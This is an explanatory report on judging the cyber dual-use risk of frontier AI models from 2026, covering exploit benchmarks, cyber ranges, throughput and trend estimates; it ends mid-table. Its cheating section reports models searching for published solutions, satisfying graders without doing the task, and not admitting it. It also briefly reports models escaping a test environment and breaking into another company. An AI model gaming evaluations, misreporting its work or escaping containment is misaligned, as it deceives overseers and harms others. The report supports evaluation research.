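# How to weigh benchmarks, anecdotes and throughput when judging the dual-use risk of AI systems

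## What are evaluators asking, and what evidence do they have?

A dual-use capability is a skill that can be used both to protect and to harm. Finding flaws in software is the usual example, since a program's owner can fix a flaw that a criminal could use to break in. AI systems have become good at this work, so developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and outside research groups need to judge how much a new system would help people who mean harm before it is released. They have three kinds of evidence: scores on standard tests, reports of particular things a model did, and counts of how much a model produces for a given amount of spending.

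In spring 2026, careful analysts reached different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and declined to release it to the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. A month later, the blog Point Estimate published *How good is Mythos?*, which pooled public test results and put the model's hacking ability only 0.75 months ahead of the existing trend. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it about seven months ahead.

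The two analyses used different tests, which explains some of the gap between them, and they also admitted different evidence. Point Estimate used only public numbers. It excluded Anthropic's case studies of newly found flaws, which were the core of Anthropic's argument, because case studies cannot be plotted on a trend line.

### What an assessment decides

After testing a model, a developer can release it to everyone, offer it only to selected users, or release it with stronger safeguards, meaning training and filters that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a release to selected users. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software received access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to search their own and open-source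 code for flaws. Developers can also offer different levels of access, as Anthropic did in October when it introduced three tiers for security professionals using its later models.

OpenAI combined the options for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release and trained it to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced security functions at first.

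If evaluators rate a model's risk too low, anyone with an account gets a new attack tool. Anthropic guesses that cybercrime already costs around $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. Rating the risk too high harms defenders. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching flaws. A developer that blocks the skill therefore blocks both uses, at least in part. OpenAI expected its safeguards on Astra to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security.

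These systems are useful to defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

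Holding a model back gives defenders a head start only until a rival offers the same skill, and how far the model is ahead of the trend roughly indicates how long that will take. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected it to take six to eighteen months, but OpenAI had a model with similar test results within weeks. If Mythos Preview was on trend, restricting it gave defenders little extra time, and those outside the programme went without it for little benefit. If it was seven months ahead, the case for the restriction is much stronger.

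### Finding a flaw and using it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Noticing that a warehouse skylight doesn't latch is like discovering a vulnerability. Working out how to get through the skylight, past the alarm and out with the goods is like developing an exploit, and it takes different skills. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both.

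An AI model can be good at finding software flaws without being good at exploiting them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit one unaided. Mythos Preview could do both, though not with every flaw. It found a 16-year-old weakness in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for a large share of internet services, but Carlini and colleagues think even a capable attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

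A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. Zero-days are especially useful evidence because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet found. But *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, flaws that are already public but that many owners have not yet patched. The patch shows attackers where to look, so a model that had never found a zero-day could still do a lot of damage if it turned fresh patches into exploits faster than people installed them.

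A language model needs a scaffold to do any of this, meaning the tools, prompts and surrounding software through which it works. Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos Preview was simple. The researchers put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started the model inside a coding tool, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, starting with the highest-ranked, and read the code, ran the program and tested possible flaws. A final copy read each report and filtered out the trivial ones. The results depend on both the model and the scaffold, so another team with a different scaffold may get better or worse results from the same model.

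### Benchmarks, anecdotes and throughput

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on several models. Anthropic's Firefox test is a small example. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, and the researchers had it try to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

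Many hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used both. On expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial exploration of a company network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

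An anecdote is a report of one thing a model did or failed to do, however well verified. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it, which confirms that the flaw was real.

Throughput is how much valid output a system yields per unit of time, money or human labour. The OpenBSD search also illustrates this. A thousand runs through the scaffold cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

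Throughput also depends on the people who check and patch what a model finds. Anthropic paid outside experts to check the most serious reports by hand before sending them on, and when it announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. A count of unchecked findings is weak evidence of how much attackers or defenders have gained.

### Ability, reliability and harm

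People who argue about a model's danger often mix up three questions: whether it can do a task at all, how reliably and cheaply it does so, and whether harm would follow.

One verified success shows that a model can do something. Failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model may succeed with a better scaffold or more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). AISI stopped its range attempts at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress.

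Measuring reliability and cost requires repeated runs and a record of the time and money they used. A model that completes The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 attempts has the ability but often fails. Two OpenAI models were more reliable on Zero Energy, a later and harder AISI range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The models would seem equal to anyone who asked only whether they could solve the range, but the difference in time and cost would matter a good deal to an attacker with many targets.

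Harm depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person or group can already do with existing tools. CSIS describes a ladder leading to a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, equipment and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A criminal gang or a state starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. The same model may therefore make a harm feasible for an expert, leave a novice well short of that point, and add almost nothing for a state that could already cause the harm.

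Direct evidence of uplift would compare similar people working with and without the model. Carlini and colleagues instead report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This anecdote bears on uplift more directly than a CTF score does, but it has no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company know far more about computers than most novices.

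The result of an attack test depends on the target as well as the attacker. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Both sides of the spring argument jumped between these questions. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without catastrophe. A few weeks without catastrophe are some evidence about harm, given that model's safeguards and who had access to it, but poor evidence about what either model could do. Anthropic argued in the opposite direction, inferring from thousands of serious flaws that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe. That may well be right, but the argument also needs evidence about who would get such a model, what they could already do, and how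 quickly software owners would patch.

### The models, April to November 2026

Most of the evidence concerns five models. Anthropic released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, but only to partners it had chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. In a report that Digital Today dates to 30 April, AISI found GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 had public versions, on which OpenAI placed strict guardrails.

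GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model in this series, serves mainly as a baseline for GPT-6 Astra, which followed on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, a capability threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compared the two models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

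OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Two weeks later, AISI published the model's Zero Energy results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

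## What does a hacking benchmark measure?

An attack on a company usually has several stages. The attacker finds a flaw, triggers it, turns it into a working exploit, and then moves through the network to whatever is worth stealing. Most hacking benchmarks test one or two of these stages and give the model the results of the earlier ones. The same score can therefore mean different things, depending on what the model was given and what it had to produce.

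### Puzzles, crashes and exploits

Capture-the-flag suites take their tasks from hacking competitions for humans. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from four competitions, in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that Cybench's creators also split puzzles into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that evaluators can see how far a model got. The tasks cover many skills, but someone designed each puzzle to have a solution, whereas ordinary software may not contain a flaw that a model can exploit.

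*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a written description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt counts if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one. This tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a crash shows that an attacker could reach the faulty code, but not that the attacker could do anything useful there.

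Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, test what happens after the crash. They chose 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, to climb a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers:

- run the faulty lines of code, which is easy because the patch shows where they are
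- trigger the bug
- gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that should contain such bugs
- read or write memory outside the sandbox
- take control of the program and run code of the attacker's choice

Software checks every rung, with no human or AI judge. For instance, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and the exploit must return it. The exploit has to succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts, so it can't rely on a fixed address.

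The ladder separates skills that a simple crash test would lump together. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 bugs, which would earn it a respectable 59% on a test that counted only crashes. It gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 but never escaped. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Its 898 flaws comprise 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Here the model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, but it doesn't see the patch. It has one attempt and two hours to build an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. Only such code can read a hidden string, which the model submits as proof. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

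### Whole attacks

Cyber ranges test whether a model can link the stages. Besides The Last Ones, AISI has a range called Cooling Tower, and OpenAI has 15 of its own. Evaluators score ranges differently, which matters when comparing results. Epoch AI notes that AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes, while CyScenarioBench, a similar test by Irregular, counts only complete runs. Mythos Preview scores 69% on The Last Ones by the first method and 30% by the second.

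Hints also change what a range measures. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers attacks on web applications and what an intruder does after getting in. Most models did substantially better at the web attacks when testers told them which addresses were vulnerable. Finding those addresses was a large part of the difficulty, and a range that provides them doesn't test that skill.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the model much less information. The targets are real phones, routers, databases and software libraries, with their normal defences where the test setup allows it. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular sets the starting position and the goal, such as copying a file from a phone's downloads folder through an app with no special permissions. Recovering a hidden string confirms success, as in a CTF.

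Irregular doesn't know a solution when it sets a challenge, so it estimates the difficulty. It considers things like the system's complexity and how closely security researchers have already examined it, then sorts the challenges into easy, medium, hard and elite. It adjusts the estimates after seeing what models do. It also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. One is an app with a unique name, installed on a phone whose browser can't legitimately list other apps. If the model mentions that name, it has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

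This realism makes failures harder to interpret, since a challenge that no model solves may have no solution. It also makes results go out of date. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which would make the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore says that evaluators should compare models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

### The missing test of discovery

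The main designs cover the stages of an attack unevenly.

| Benchmark | Find the flaw | Trigger it | Build an exploit | Move through a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes, in a puzzle | Yes | Yes | No |
| CyberGym | Description supplied | Yes | No | No |
| ExploitBench | Patch supplied | Yes | Yes | No |
| ExploitGym | Supplied | Supplied | Yes | No |
| The Last Ones | Yes, planted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
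| FrontierCyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly planned |

Few benchmarks measure how well a model finds unknown flaws by reading source code, although such discoveries were central to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this skill on which the best models still had much room to improve.

Grading is also difficult because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. A report that doesn't match the answer key could be a mistake or a discovery. In *AgentCyberRange*, models reported valid flaws that were missing from the key, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI workflows.

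There are partial substitutes. *BountyBench*, from 2025, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in 25 real systems. *CyberGym* has an optional setting for discovery, and also reports a search of 431 open-source projects in which models found 25 zero-days. The search showed that the models could find new flaws, but without a fixed set of answers it couldn't measure how many they missed. *Introducing dfbench v1* describes a private benchmark of flaws in code repositories, built by depthfirst, a company that sells security tools.

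SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, tests both discovery and exploitation. The model must find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency, and use it to steal the money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran a version with 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them. A perfect score on 12 small programs doesn't show how well the model would find flaws in a browser or an operating system.

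### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are the best evidence for comparing models. Lee and Brumley ran nine models on the same 41 bugs with the same tools, instructions and number of turns, and repeated every run three times. Variations in the setup brought the total to 2,337 runs. If one model gets much further than another under these conditions, the likely reason is the model itself.

It is hard to measure an AI system's hacking ability through zero-day hunting. Irregular observes that the results depend on the target, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. Once the finder discloses a flaw, nobody can repeat the search on equal terms.

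A benchmark also records failures, which can be as informative as the successes. In ExploitBench, they showed two patterns that a list of successful exploits would not have shown. The publicly available models often stopped making progress with many turns left, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have let them escape the sandbox. Their failures also depended on the type of bug. Several models gained some control of memory through bugs in WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in browsers, but none did so through bugs in V8's compiler, which require reasoning about how several optimisation stages interact.

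These comparisons are valid only if the tasks work and the models solve them in the intended way. Otherwise, scores can be too high or too low.

### Saturation and broken tasks

When Cybench was new, the best model solved 17.5% of its tasks without help, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In 2026 Anthropic reported a score near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. Two models that both score 98% on a saturated benchmark may differ widely on harder work. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Anthropic's Mythos Preview when the company announced the model.

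ExploitBench and ExploitGym filled the gap within weeks, but harder tests also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. An old benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or rank smaller models, but it can no longer measure how capable the best ones are.

Unsolvable tasks can cap benchmark scores well below 100%, making every model look weaker and closer to its rivals than it is. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. The correction for ExploitGym is much larger. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, even with the standard defences off, so Epoch AI counts about 584 of the 898 tasks as solvable. On that basis, Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 27% instead of 17%, and its lead over GPT-5.5,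 which had 120, grows from about four percentage points to six.

### Contamination

Benchmarks built on published flaws have a different weakness, which is contamination. A test is contaminated when its tasks or answers were in the model's training data, and this inflates scores. For an old flaw, the training data may include the patch, an explanation and even a complete exploit. A model that has memorized these could still help an attacker whose target has not installed the patch, but its score would overstate how well it handles a flaw it has never seen.

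Lee and Brumley designed their grader partly to limit memorisation. Models submitted 429 exploits that contained fixed memory addresses, whether leaked or guessed, and all of them failed because the memory layout changed. The models still drew on general techniques from their training, much as a human expert would. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run, only that the grader doesn't reward copying.

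A more direct remedy is to use tasks that the model cannot have seen. The 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench come from thefts reported after the training data of every tested model ended, but this restriction makes the test very small. depthfirst keeps its scored tasks private. It also removed any task in which a model cited the flaw's public identifier or named the flaw without opening the file that contained it.

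### Cheating

A model can also find the answer during the test, even when the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore distinguishes this from contaminated training data. Some models search the internet for published solutions. Others find answers that the evaluators accidentally left in the test environment, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task. In CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications, several models produced the effect the grader was checking for without using the intended flaw.

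The largest audit of this behaviour on Cybench is *Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode. They tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set didn't mention cheating, one asked the model to solve the task legitimately, and one threatened automatic failure and listed the forbidden actions. An AI judge read each transcript, a program searched for suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

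In the 506 runs without a warning, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only passes with no sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Nearly all the cheating involved web searches.

Earlier audits found much less, but they counted different things.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Cybench runs that succeeded by cheating | about 0.3% of runs |
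| Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Cybench passes that involved cheating | 3.4% of passes |
| AISI, 2026 | Runs of its own tests with an attempt to cheat | 7.8–14.1%, depending on the model |
| Dreadnode, 2026, no warning | Cybench passes that involved cheating | 37.1% of passes |
| Dreadnode, 2026, no warning | Cybench tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% of tasks |

Kouremetis and colleagues give the first two figures above, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's. Even compared like for like, Dreadnode's rate is about eleven times that of Stein and colleagues, partly because Dreadnode gave the models web search tools and, in these runs, no rule against using them to find solutions. It also counted a search as cheating if the query named the competition or the puzzle, even if the model found no solution. Even if "cheating"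 is too harsh a word for using a search engine that the tester provided, the score is misleading because it suggests that the model did the hacking itself.

The 15-point gap probably overstates how much cheating inflated the models' apparent ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. When the instructions asked for a legitimate solution, the clean pass rate rose to 36.0%. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 tasks without a warning, only 8 of them cleanly. With the milder warning it passed 20, all cleanly, so its original score was about right. Across all the models, 36.0% is a better estimate of ability than 26.1%, which puts the inflation closer to five or six points. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could move a model's result by about four tasks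 out of 23, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

Evaluators can catch much of this cheating by reading transcripts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish, and that they know of no successful cheating that has affected those results. Asking the models doesn't work well, because they often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Kouremetis and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all test hacking ability, but none of the company reports they reviewed mentioned checking those results for cheating.

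Strict scoring rules can also understate a model's ability. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 hidden strings, but only 120 counted, because it captured the other 90 using a different flaw from the one supplied. Sometimes the models had found a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes they had abandoned the supplied one as hopeless and searched for another. The rule makes sense for testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but a real attacker would accept any flaw that worked.

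### Scaffolds, budgets and refusals

A poor scaffold makes a model look weaker than it is. Lee and Brumley tested the effect by adding automatic reminders, for example when a model had gone fifty turns without submitting anything. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, with many more of its runs ending early because of technical failures. When they ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, it managed to run its own code on one bug, which it had not done in the standard setup, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. An attacker can try several scaffolds and keep the best, so a result from a single plain scaffold is closer to a minimum of what the model can do.

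Short time limits also lower scores, especially for strong models. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of the standard two. Claude Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its roughly 15 successful exploits in the first half hour. Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours and had not clearly levelled off, so the two-hour limit understated the gap between the models.

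The unit used to limit a model's attempt also matters. A limit on clock time penalises a model that runs on slow or busy servers, and in ExploitGym some models took about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. A limit on turns, as in ExploitBench, avoids that problem, but a turn that uses little compute counts the same as one that uses a lot.

Some failures have little to do with ability. GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, even though OpenAI had switched off its filters for the study. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. That result helps judge what a member of the public could do with a simple request, but it doesn't measure what the model can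 do.

### Missing defences

Scores overstate what a model could do in practice if the targets are easier than real ones. ExploitGym's main results come from software with standard protections switched off, including one that shuffles the locations of code and data in memory so that an attacker can't predict them. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the protections on, successes across the seven models fell from 369 to 69. The strongest models still found ways around the protections in a fair number of cases.

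ExploitBench leaves V8's protections on, so its test conditions are closer to what an attacker would face, but Lee and Brumley warn against reading its scores as a rate of successful attacks. The benchmark does not test whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure which version the target runs, or whether it can evade security software.

Human defenders can also stop an attack. The Last Ones had nobody watching for intruders, and Irregular mentions alarms and monitoring only as a possible extension of FrontierCyber. A model could do well on such tests while being so easy to detect that a competent security team would quickly shut it out.

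### Flaws that nobody had published

An October study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), tested models on flaws with no published solutions. It used five software environments. Four involved flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and the makers had not yet patched. For the fifth, they built a variant of a communication protocol. Seven combinations of model and scaffold had three hours to attack the software or repair it. Automatic graders scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair had to leave the software working.

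Attacks averaged about 0.36 across the five environments and repairs about 0.19. Attacks scored higher in three environments, by as much as 0.60 to 0.08, and repairs scored higher in the other two. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 at attack and 0.22 at repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 at attack and 0.23 at repair. An evaluator who tested one model on one program could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether AI favours attackers.

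The researchers also tested three older models on 209 published flaws. The best attacker, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 201 of them, or 96%. That figure is not comparable with the 0.36 on the unpublished tasks, so the difference can't be attributed simply to contamination. On the published flaws, an attack only had to reproduce visible signs of the flaw, and the model had crash reports to help it. The unpublished tasks had their own scoring rules with partial credit, and different models attempted them. Heldt and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of publication from differences in difficulty, scoring and choice of system.

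The study shows that current models can make progress on flaws whose solutions they could not look up, so memory is unlikely to explain all of their success on older benchmarks. To measure how much memory contributes, researchers would have to test the same models on published and unpublished flaws of similar difficulty and score both sets the same way. Until someone does, a high score on published flaws is good evidence about attacks on unpatched software and weaker evidence about zero-days.

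A benchmark that passes a repair as soon as the known exploit fails will overstate how much the model helps defenders. Heldt and colleagues checked for other exploits after a defending model had blocked the original one, and in 92 of 524 checks at least one still worked, though some of these checks caught repairs that the model had not finished.

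## Was Claude Mythos Preview on trend or seven months ahead?

Point Estimate and Epoch AI tried to answer this question with benchmark scores, about five weeks apart. Their estimates differ widely for Mythos Preview but are fairly close for GPT-5.5.

| Months ahead of trend | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Point Estimate, May | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) |
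| Epoch AI, June | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

The two analyses roughly agree about GPT-5.5, so their dispute probably comes more from the data on Mythos Preview than from statistical method. In the weeks between the two analyses, researchers published harder tests and AISI reported on a stronger version of the model. Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate of that version's skill at developing exploits, though the real lead could be as short as three months. On general hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are hard to tell apart.

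### A trend line for each test

In *How good is Mythos?*, Point Estimate analysed each test separately. For each test with enough earlier results, it fitted a trend to the best scores before Mythos Preview and measured how many months ahead of that trend the model reached its score.

The trend is a straight line on a logit scale, which replaces a score p with ln(p / (1 − p)). Scores can't go above 100%, so progress in percentage points has to slow down near the top. The logit scale adjusts for this, so a rise from 95% to 98% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 73%. If the line for a test rises by 0.2 a month, a new model that sits 0.15 above the line is 0.75 months ahead.

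Point Estimate then refitted the lines many times to resampled data, each time taking the median lead across the tests. The median sensibly protects against one freak result, but it also discards a large lead on only a few tests. For example, leads of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 7 months have a median of 0.75 months.

The choice of tests therefore matters a lot. Point Estimate drew on AISI's puzzles, CyberGym, progress through The Last Ones, and CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test in which a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them. None of these isolates the step from a known flaw to a working exploit. Measuring a trend also requires results from earlier models, and none of them had completed The Last Ones, so the number of completed runs had no trend to compare with.

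Point Estimate called the pooled figure a sanity check and said that most of the individual tests couldn't rule out a lead of several months. The article was responding to some very strong claims, including one from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth". In 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the person who made that claim concedes that the wording was mistaken, but still thinks AI has become a huge deal for cybersecurity.

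### One scale for all the tests

Epoch AI used about fifteen tests to estimate a single ability for each model, which it calls the Cyber-ECI (ECI stands for Epoch Capabilities Index). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the index:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases, which depends on how varied the test's questions are.

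The formula shows why two quite different models can look alike on an easy test. Suppose one model has ability 3, another has ability 4, and α is 1.

| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Ability 4 | 98% | 50% |

If each test had 40 tasks, the models would differ by about one task on the easy test and nine on the hard one. One lucky guess could close the first gap. The score rises with ability at a rate of α × p × (1 − p), where p is the current score. With α at 1, the rate is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only about 0.05 at 95%. Very hard tests have the same problem, because every model scores close to zero.

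The index estimates each test's difficulty from models' scores, so nobody has to set it by hand. If the same models score 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second test is harder, and their scores put both tests on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. A new test can count immediately if some older models have taken it too. Point Estimate's method couldn't use the new test until it had built up a history.

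Epoch AI fits the index by finding the abilities that minimize the squared error between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It then sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 and 150 to two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It repeats the fit on random resamples of each model's test results and reports the middle 90% of the estimates as an interval. For Mythos Preview, the interval runs from 3 to 13 months ahead of trend, so the estimate depends heavily on which results are included.

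Epoch AI also warns against using the index to judge how fast hacking ability has improved over the years, because the method forces scores in each field to rise at about the same pace as the general index. The index can still show a single model jumping ahead, which is what the dispute is about.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Some of the early results came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during training. Epoch AI found that this version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so people who called the two models equal may have been right about the early version. According to a reader's comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the CTI-REALM result also came from that checkpoint.

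AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones changed as well, which is why secondary reports disagree.

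| Report | GPT-5.5, completed runs | Mythos Preview, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical report at launch, April | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 (given as the highest on record) |
| AISI on 30 April, as reported by Axios and The Decoder | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |

AISI's May post explains the change for Mythos Preview but not for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's result may have changed because AISI tested a different variant. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart in AISI's post that labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", though AISI's text just calls it GPT-5.5. The most recent figure, 3 of 10, is the natural comparison for the newer Mythos Preview, but an unchanged model could easily produce all three results of 1, 2 and 3 successes out of 10.

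### What ten attempts can show

In early May, Axios presented OpenAI's 2 successes in 10 attempts, against 3 in 10 for Claude Mythos Preview, as a sign that OpenAI had nearly caught up. Ten attempts are too few to show either a gap or a tie. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or more times, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times.

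| Completed runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
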